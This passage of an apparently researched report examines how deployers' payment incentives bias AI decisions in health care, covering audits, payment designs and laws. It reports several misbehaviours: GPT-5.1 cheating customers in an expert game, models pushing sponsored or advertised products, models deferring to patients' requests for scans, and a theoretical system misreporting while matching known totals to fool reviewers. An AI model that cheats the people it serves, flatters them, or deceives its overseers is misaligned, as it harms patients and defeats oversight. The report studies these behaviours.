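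How an organisation earns its income also affects whether it uses AI at all. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told Medical Economics (2026) that current payment models often give no incentive to adopt clinical AI that could improve care. A hospital that earns fees from scans may never buy software that identifies unnecessary ones, and an audit of the AI systems it does use wouldn't reveal this.

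The evidence is thinnest for health chatbots aimed at the public. Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, identified five sources with direct evidence on how such systems answer or affect users. None showed a chatbot steering people toward its owner's services or income, and one study found language models' answers less commercially biased than internet search. Some of the team work for LUX MED, a health care company in Warsaw, but their caution seems right, because a company that could make its chatbot favour its own clinic hasn't necessarily done so.

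### A classifier has no conscience

Most doctors give some weight to patients' benefit, which limits how much payment can change their decisions. A classifier applies whatever threshold it has, so patients' benefit affects its decisions only as much as the people who built and configured the system allowed.

A doctor told to refuse everyone below a 70 percent chance of need might still make an exception at 65 percent for someone in obvious pain. Software applying the same rule would refuse that patient, so the bias could be larger than in studies of doctors. But software could also make the bias smaller. Even at a hospital with honest managers, a few doctors may overtreat patients to increase their fees, which a classifier with a well-chosen threshold would not do. The direction of the change depends on whether the deployer cares more or less about patients than the doctors did.

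### Language models have some norms, but they also take instructions

Language models are a harder case because they learn from text that includes medical and ethical writing, and developers then train them to behave well. They might therefore resist an instruction that harms someone. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, almost never suggested a payday lender to a user in financial trouble.

Researchers could test this in medicine by giving a model the same patient cases several times and changing only one sentence. That sentence would describe the clinic as earning a fee per service, describe it as receiving a fixed sum per patient, or not mention payment. There seems to be no published experiment of exactly this kind, but several are similar.

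Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a case presented by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, in which a short boy had low growth hormone levels with no clear cause. When a researcher told GPT-4 to assess the boy as a specialist in children's hormones, it recommended treatment. When told to take the perspective of a health insurance representative, it gave a scientific rationale for refusing treatment. This is a single case with an old model, and the prompt specified a role rather than a payment rule, so GPT-4 may just have imitated how insurers argue.

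*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) comes closer to testing a financial incentive. Copies of GPT-5.1 played a game in which only the expert knows what is wrong with the customer. A customer has either a big problem or a small one. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Having the problem solved is worth 10 to the customer. Unless a rule forbids it, an expert can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

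In one-round games without such rules, GPT-5.1 always did that, both when told to maximise its own payoff and when given no goal. Undertreating a customer with a big problem saves the expert 4 and costs the customer 10. An expert with an α above 0.4 would not do it, so the model behaved as if its α were no higher than that. When it was told to care only about fairness or the players' total payoff, it mostly stopped cheating.

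The game labelled the players A and B and never mentioned illness. The model was also instructed to find a strategy and plan ahead, which may have encouraged it to play to win. The result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 would undertreat a patient, but it suggests that concern for the other person may be absent unless the wording prompts it.

Advertisements have also changed models' medical advice. In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026), 12 models chose treatments for 33 cases written by doctors, with or without a labelled drug advertisement before the case. They chose the advertised drug 47.6 percent of the time with the advertisement and 35 percent without it. The shift was often between acceptable drugs, and models did not choose clearly inferior drugs noticeably more often when they were advertised.

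Nobody told the models that anyone would profit, so they were responding to sales text, not a payment rule. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French blog post about the same experiment, reports an effect of more than 20 percentage points in all three Gemini models and no clear effect in the three most advanced Claude models. If models differ this much, a deployer can choose one that is easier to influence.

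A deployer can also write instructions that override a model's training. Wójcik and colleagues cite a study in which hidden instructions produced health disinformation in 88 of 100 responses. Instructions that favour the customer may work less well. Maier and colleagues found that the most effective ones reduced GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations only from 45 to 26 percent.

### What reviewers can miss

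A person who must confirm each decision could correct the bias, but only if they have time and are willing to disagree. ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each refusal, and *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (2025) lists a Connecticut lawsuit alleging that the doctors could refuse claims without opening patients' records. Doctors' reviews also corrected little of the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

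Checking a system's overall results may not reveal the problem either. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses an AI system whose aims may conflict with those of the person relying on it. In its example, scaled here to 1,000 patients, the person knows that 400 need a risky treatment but not which ones. The system can separate the 400 who need it from the 600 who don't. It falsely reports that nobody in the smaller group needs the treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 600 is 400, so the report matches the total the person already knows. The person then treats the 600 patients who don't need it and none of those who do.

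The example assumes a system that is trying to do harm, which few deployers would want, but the same weakness could hide a profitable error. An insurer's software could approve the expected number of rehabilitation requests while favouring patients who will have short, cheap stays. A reviewer would have to examine individual cases to notice.

Review can still help, as WISeR's clinician rule did when Innovaccer's software wasn't ready. The claim that review doesn't cancel the bias is most convincing where reviewers work for the deployer and have little time for each case.

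### One setting for everyone

A patient who disagrees with one doctor can ask another, who may judge differently, but asking the same software again is much less useful. A new version of the software can also change everyone's advice at once. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT’s reliability in answering questions about short stature*, GPT-4 recommended seeing a specialist in 81 and 85 percent of answers in two rounds of testing, while GPT-4o did so in 34 percent. The study doesn't link this change to revenue, but a change that happened to save a deployer money could spread just as fast. Kohane estimates that a 3 percent fall in authorization rates across a system could redirect billions of dollars.

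A competitor's product may make the same mistake. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports that five leading models favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The researchers linked this to the brands' online visibility.

People with access to an AI system can read its threshold or instructions, whereas nobody can look up a doctor's α. However, *TourMart* warns that outsiders can't audit companies' internal rules for chatbots, and that these rules can stop working unnoticed when the model changes. Auditors therefore have to test what a system does as well as read its settings.

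A more accurate system should also leave fewer patients for whom payment can change the decision. But improvements on paper don't always reach patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found that reviewers preferred treatment plans made with a language model's help, while doctors on site saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

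In a theoretical model from *Doing Less for More* (2025), experts who become more accurate at diagnosis can become more likely to undertreat customers deliberately. A customer whose problem persists tends to return to the same expert, because finding another takes effort, so an incomplete repair can bring in more business.

### Aligned with whom?

An aligned AI system does what people want, but the people involved may want different things. Autor and colleagues start from intent alignment, which means that a system tries to behave as its deployer intends. By this definition, an insurer's software is aligned if it refuses doubtful requests as strictly as the insurer wants, though it can still fail its nominal objective of approving covered care.

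GPT-5.1 promoted sponsors even after being instructed to put the customer first. This is a failure of intent alignment, and better training could fix it. But making a system more obedient could worsen payment bias, because it would more faithfully follow instructions that profit the deployer. When a deployer deliberately sets up a system to protect the deployer's own income, the misalignment is between the deployer and the people it serves, and the software passes it on.

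*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the instructions we give AI systems to employment contracts, which can't cover every situation. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that is in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. Law, custom and common sense fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

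Coverage rules also leave some cases unsettled. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) gives the example of a joint injection with mixed evidence, for which approval depends more on the insurer's judgement than on published criteria. A doctor reviewing the request can draw on medical training and some concern for the patient. A classifier relies on patterns in its training labels, which may be the insurer's own past decisions. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about law and medicine, so they may handle such cases better than a classifier, unless the deployer instructs them otherwise.

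Payment bias can also arise when a deployer wants accurate decisions. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) showed that rewarding only the measurable parts of a job draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers paid for test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. In insurance, wrongful approvals are easier to measure than wrongful refusals.

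Suppose version A of an insurer's software makes 50 wrongful approvals and 50 wrongful refusals, while version B makes 30 wrongful approvals and 120 wrongful refusals. If the insurer discovers every wrongful approval but only a tenth of the wrongful refusals, it records 55 errors for version A and 42 for version B. It therefore keeps version B, even though B makes 150 errors and A makes 100. If its managers wanted the more accurate version, they have chosen the wrong one by their own standard as well as the patients'.

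### Other explanations for the same errors

AI systems also give too much or too little care for reasons unrelated to their deployers' income. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested language models on clinical cases and found that the models differed in their mix of harmful recommendations and unnecessary escalations.

Some technical failures look like attempts to make money. Nine models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for higher-income patients than for others with identical clinical details, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), models gave in to simulated patients' requests for CT scans 44 percent of the time. A clinic that charges for scans would profit from both errors, but a tendency to please people could explain the second without any financial incentive.

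Systems can also inherit bias from earlier decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave models three past cases to consult for each new decision. Marking those cases as approved instead of denied raised the approval rate by 31 to 54 percentage points. An insurer that gives its model mostly denied cases could therefore get more denials, regardless of who pays for the care.

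Fear of liability can encourage tests while discouraging drugs. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot routinely cautioned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests freely. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with safeguards that developers add because of liability.

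A stricter system may also be removing waste. *Trends in Low-Value Care Following a Payer-Initiated Audit and Feedback Intervention* notes that hospitals with weaker financial incentives to provide more care tend to provide less low-value care.

| Explanation | Comparison to make | Result that would point to payment |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | The same model and similar patients, with deployers paid in opposite ways | Errors lean in opposite directions once the deployers have adjusted their settings |
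| Inherited decisions or coverage rules | The same rules and training data, with and without the deployer bearing the cost | The deployer refuses more when it bears the cost |
| Fear of liability | Services with similar legal risk but different profit | The system recommends the more profitable services more often |
| Justified thrift | Independent doctors' judgements of cases near the threshold, using the standard the deployer promised | The system refuses care that meets the standard, more often when the deployer bears the cost |

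These causes can overlap. An insurer's past decisions may be strict because it has always paid the bills, and a model that learns from them will repeat that strictness even if nobody at the company now thinks about money. Fear of liability doesn't easily explain why one insurer would record more diagnoses and approve less care, but careful record-keeping combined with justified thrift could explain both.

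## Which payment designs and checks reduce the bias?

A payer that wants less biased decisions can change how it pays or try to catch the errors. Economists have tested new payment designs on doctors and students, and some of the best evidence on checks comes from polluting factories in India. Nobody seems to have tested either approach on AI deployers, so applying them there again means inferring that deployers respond to money roughly as other organisations do.

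### Mixing a fixed sum with fees

Fees encourage too much care and a fixed sum too little, so a mixture might cancel out much of the bias, as Ellis and McGuire's model predicts. Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Introducing Mixed Payment Systems for Physicians* (2015) with 213 students, 32 of them studying medicine. The set-up resembled the Bonn experiment. In the main comparison, 126 of the students worked first under pure fees or a pure fixed sum and then under a mixture.

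Patients needed five services on average. Under pure fees, students earned 2 Taler per service, and a student interested only in profit would have provided ten services. One mixed scheme cut the fee to 1.2 Taler and added a fixed sum, so that profit peaked at six services. The table shows all six schemes.

| Payment | Most profitable number of services | Average number provided | Share of possible benefit patients received |
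|---|---|---|---|
| Fees only | 10 | 7.11 | 73% |
| Fee of 1.6 plus a fixed sum | 8 | 6.92 | 74% |
| Fee of 1.2 plus a fixed sum | 6 | 5.50 | 91% |
| Fee of 0.8 plus a fixed sum | 4 | 4.67 | 94% |
| Fee of 0.4 plus a fixed sum | 2 | 3.66 | 80% |
| Fixed sum only | 0 | 3.33 | 78% |

The two middle mixtures removed about three-quarters of the average excess under fees and four-fifths of the average shortfall under the fixed sum. The weaker mixtures had little effect, so adding a token fee to capitation may not be worthwhile. Every mixture left some deviation from the best quantity.

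Unlike real payers, the researchers knew what patients needed and could set the most profitable quantity close to it. Even so, one fee can't suit every patient. A scheme in which profit peaks at six services still encourages three too many for a mildly ill patient and one too few for a severely ill one.

Payers could also pay companies that review care a mixture of a fee per review and a share of savings. In the earlier example of a $4,000 procedure under WISeR, a company that gave patients' benefit a weight (α) of 0.1 gained by refusing everyone. Suppose CMS cut the company's share of savings from 25 percent to about 11 percent, so that each refusal earned $400 instead of $900, and made up the difference with a fee per review. The procedure does $9,000 of good or $1,000 of harm, so the company's threshold would fall to (1,000 + 400/0.1)/10,000 = 0.50, the efficient level. But for a company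 with an α of 0.5, the threshold would be (1,000 + 400/0.5)/10,000 = 0.18, which is too low. CMS would have to know each company's α to choose the right share.

### Paying for correct decisions

Performance pay rewards the correct decision, whichever decision that is. Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Physician performance pay*, tested it on 104 German primary care doctors, using similar imaginary patients. In the first stage, the doctors received a fixed €25 per patient. In the second, they also received a bonus if the number of services they chose was within one of the best number for the patient. The bonus raised the highest possible profit by 5 percent for about half of the doctors and by 20 percent for the others.

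The smaller bonus raised the average number of services from 4.27 to 4.58, and the larger one raised it to 4.63. Since patients needed five on average, the bonuses cut the shortfall by 43 and 49 percent. The smaller bonus worked nearly as well, but it cost more than "5 percent" suggests. Severely ill patients are expensive to treat, so the bonus had to cover that expense before it could add to profit. The smaller bonus for such a patient was €10.25, or 41 percent of the fixed sum.

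Performance pay can correct both kinds of error. *Physicians' Incentives, Patients' Characteristics, and Quality of Care* (Brosig-Koch, Groß and colleagues, 2021) reports on 107 people, including 20 doctors, who were first paid either fees or a fixed sum. Under both payments, adding a performance bonus reduced the average gap between the number of services provided and the best number for the patient from about 1.8 to about 0.6. Patients' benefit rose from roughly 71 to 90 percent of the maximum. The bonus helped most where the original payment did most harm, with mildly ill patients gaining most under fees and severely ill patients gaining most under the fixed sum.

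A bonus can also weaken people's concern for patients. In *Physician Performance Pay*, Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found signs of this in an earlier experiment with students, for around a third of the patients who had received exactly the right care before the bonus. Among the 104 doctors, they found signs of it for 7 percent of all patients. The two figures have different denominators, so they don't show that doctors are much less susceptible than students.

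In the doctors' experiment, giving a severely ill patient the seventh service cost the doctor €3.25 both before and after the bonus was introduced, and six services were enough to earn the bonus. A doctor who dropped the seventh service only after the bonus was introduced wasn't responding to a higher cost. The doctor may have cared less about the patient, or may have started to treat the bonus rule as the definition of good care. Although a classifier doesn't care about patients, the team that configures it does, and that team might stop asking whether patients are getting the care they need and ask only whether the system has met its target.

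Results from real clinics are mixed, and Brosig-Koch and colleagues suggest biased measures and incomplete data among the possible reasons. In the experiments, the payer could tell whether a decision was within one service of the best. A government that pays an insurer has to hire doctors to review cases to find that out. It also has to make the bonus large enough to influence decisions, but WISeR's quality multiplier changes a company's payment by at most 10 percent.

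Competition for patients might reduce some of the bias without a bonus. In *The Effects of Competition on Medical Service Provision* (Brosig-Koch, Hehenkamp and Kokot, 2016), pairs of students played rival doctors for 20 rounds, and two of every four patients went to whichever rival offered the greater benefit. Competition could reduce both kinds of error, though some pairs tacitly colluded, especially when they were paid by fees. These patients always recognised the better doctor, whereas real patients can seldom tell which insurer's software is more accurate, and patients under WISeR can't choose their reviewer.

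### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a company gains g from each wrongful refusal, auditors detect a share d of these refusals, and the fine is F. A company that cares only about money will stop making refusals it knows to be wrong if

d × F > g

If a company gains $900 and auditors have a 10 percent chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $9,000. If the company must also return the $900 when caught, a fine above $8,100 is enough, because its total loss then exceeds $9,000.

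But companies rarely know that a refusal is wrong. Suppose a patient has a probability p of needing the care, and auditors can establish the truth later. The expected fine for a refusal is then p × d × F, so the company approves only when

p > g / (d × F)

With a fine of $9,000, the threshold is 1, and the company still refuses everyone whose need is in any doubt. A fine of $18,000 lowers the threshold to 0.50, and a fine of $90,000 lowers it to 0.10. A regulator could therefore use fines to set almost any threshold, including one so low that the company approves a lot of unnecessary care.

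Better detection can replace larger fines. If auditors caught half of all wrongful refusals, the $18,000 fine could fall to $3,600. But if regulators learn about errors only through appeals, the chance of detection is zero for a patient who never appeals, so no fine will protect that patient.

Actual penalties are often weak. Large insurers can easily absorb state fines, according to Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results*. Employer health plans come under ERISA, a federal law on workers' benefits. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, calls the law's remedies for patients notoriously limited. If a patient who sues can win only the care the plan owed anyway, F is zero and a wrongful refusal costs the plan little more than its legal fees.

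### Who pays the checker

Payment also affects the people who look for errors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly report by a private auditor. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and often paid them less than proper measurements would have cost.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants. They randomly assigned half of the plants to a system with four changes:

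- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, although 59 percent actually were, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system made false reports of compliance 80 percent less likely. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn their true emissions.

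Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more accurately under the new one, where the plant no longer controlled their pay and someone checked their work. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is some of the best evidence that changing incentives can correct biased judgements.

The four changes were made at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeated readings. Medical need is also harder to measure than smoke. Engineers should get similar readings from the same chimney, but doctors may honestly disagree about whether a patient needed another week of nursing. Audits of medical decisions therefore probably need several reviewers per case.

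A law that required insurers to have their AI audited, but let each insurer choose and pay the auditor, would recreate Gujarat's old system. Insurers could instead pay into a common fund, which a regulator would use to pay the auditors it assigns and to recheck some of their work.

### Auditing approvals as well as refusals

An auditor who examines only refusals can find only care that was wrongly refused. If those errors lead to fines, the insurer can avoid them by approving more, and the auditor won't see how much of the extra care is unnecessary. Auditing only approvals encourages the insurer to refuse too much instead. Auditors therefore need random samples of both. Overturned appeals can't replace these samples, because they exclude all approvals and any refusal that nobody contested.

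Suppose an insurer approves 8,800 requests a year and refuses 1,200. A simple random sample of 500 decisions would contain only about 60 refusals, so the auditors draw 250 approvals and 250 refusals. They find that 12 percent of the refusals and 4 percent of the approvals were wrong. Over the whole year, those rates imply 144 wrongful refusals and 352 wrongful approvals. The insurer makes more wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals, even though a refusal is three times as likely to be wrong as an approval.

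With samples of this size, however, the true numbers could plausibly be about 95 to 190 wrongful refusals and 140 to 565 wrongful approvals. These ranges overlap, so the auditors couldn't be confident which error was more common. Reviewing 1,000 approvals would narrow the range for wrongful approvals to roughly 245 to 460, which is enough to show that they were more common. Approvals need the larger sample because a small error rate applies to so many of them.

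Auditors should judge each case without knowing what the insurer decided. They should apply the standard the insurer promised its members, since a stricter or looser standard would change which decisions count as errors.

Restricting an AI system's information can also limit the damage before any audit. Fudenberg and Liang study how much information to give a system that may be working against the people who rely on it. Suppose only a quarter of patients need a treatment, and the system receives one new fact, which separates 1 percent of patients from the rest. The system can then cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 percent. More information increases both the good and the harm it could do. An insurer's regulator could apply the same idea by letting new software decide only a small, well-defined group of cases until audits show which way it errs.

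### How often people overrule the software

Many safeguards depend on a person to correct the software, but there seem to be no published figures on how often insurers' reviewers correct it. The closest evidence in health care comes from the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The doctors' choices there raised the Black share of enrolled patients slightly above what random selection within each score band would have produced. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it about ten times as much.

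As far as we know, nobody punished those doctors for departing from the score. The staff who allegedly had to keep nursing stays within 1 percent of nH Predict's forecasts would have had much less freedom to depart from them, and Cigna's doctors would have had little chance to find reasons to disagree in 1.2 seconds.

Publishing the share of recommendations that reviewers overrule would help, but that share doesn't measure how many mistakes they miss. Suppose software recommends 1,000 refusals and reviewers correctly overrule 20 of them. The override rate is 2 percent whether the software made only those 20 mistakes or made 100 and the reviewers missed 80. A regulator could directly measure the share of mistakes that reviewers catch by mixing into their caseload some recommendations that independent doctors had already found to be wrong.

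Reviewers should also check whichever answer makes the deployer more money. For an insurer under capitation, that means checking refusals. A dental practice that charges for each crown earns more by treating, so its reviewers should check the software's recommendations to treat.

### What the law requires

Federal guidance on insurers' use of AI is fairly sparse, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), but CMS has set limits for Medicare Advantage plans. Since January 2024, these plans have had to follow original Medicare's coverage criteria, and a doctor or another suitable health professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity. In February 2024, CMS clarified that a plan may use an algorithm to help make decisions but must consider each patient's circumstances. A predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending coverage.

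California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, has similar requirements for state-regulated health plans and insurers. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law also lets state regulators inspect the software. By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights, which cites KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). More legislatures were taking up the issue by July, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026).

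Most of these rules specify who makes the decision and what that person must consider, but they don't change the payment. An insurer that must put a doctor in charge of refusals still employs the doctor and still keeps the money when the doctor refuses. Medicare's rule also sets the standard of coverage, so auditors can at least check decisions against it.

In June 2024, after the rule took effect, UnitedHealthcare refused requests for skilled nursing about as often as in 2022, but it refused requests for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals less often. The rule may have contributed to these falls, but so may the Senate investigation and bad publicity.

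State laws also leave out many people. Becker's *Federal vs. state AI rules* explains that ERISA usually exempts private employers' self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims, from state insurance laws. Stateline reports that state laws don't cover 156 million people, but this figure seems to include everyone with employer insurance, so the true number is probably lower. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

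The remaining state laws face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to override most state regulation of AI, according to PYMNTS. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't do this by itself, though the threat of Justice Department action still puts pressure on states. Congress could override state laws, but by late May 2026 it had passed no significant law on AI in health care. A single federal standard would be simpler for insurers that operate in many states, but it might protect patients less than some states' laws do now.

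### What an outsider would need to know

Outsiders could test a system for payment bias if its deployer disclosed four things.

| Disclosure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | How heavily the deployer weighs one error against the other | The scores may not be accurate probabilities |
| Outcome the model learned to predict | Whether the model estimates need or a substitute, such as cost or past approvals | The substitute may match need for some groups but not others |
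| Payment terms | Which error earns the deployer more, and how much | Targets and bonuses for staff may pull the other way |
| Error rates in both directions | Which way the errors lean | The deployer may count only the errors that somebody reported |

The figures would be most useful if a deployer reported them separately for each way it is paid. An insurer could publish its threshold and error rates both for plans in which it pays the bills itself and for plans in which it only processes claims for large employers, so that outsiders could compare the two.

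Monahan notes that companies often protect coverage algorithms as trade secrets. They could also object to disclosure on the grounds that doctors who knew the threshold would word their requests to get just above it. The concern is fair for the threshold and perhaps for the model's inputs. Payment terms and error rates would hardly help doctors game the system, so a regulator could publish those and show the rest only to auditors.
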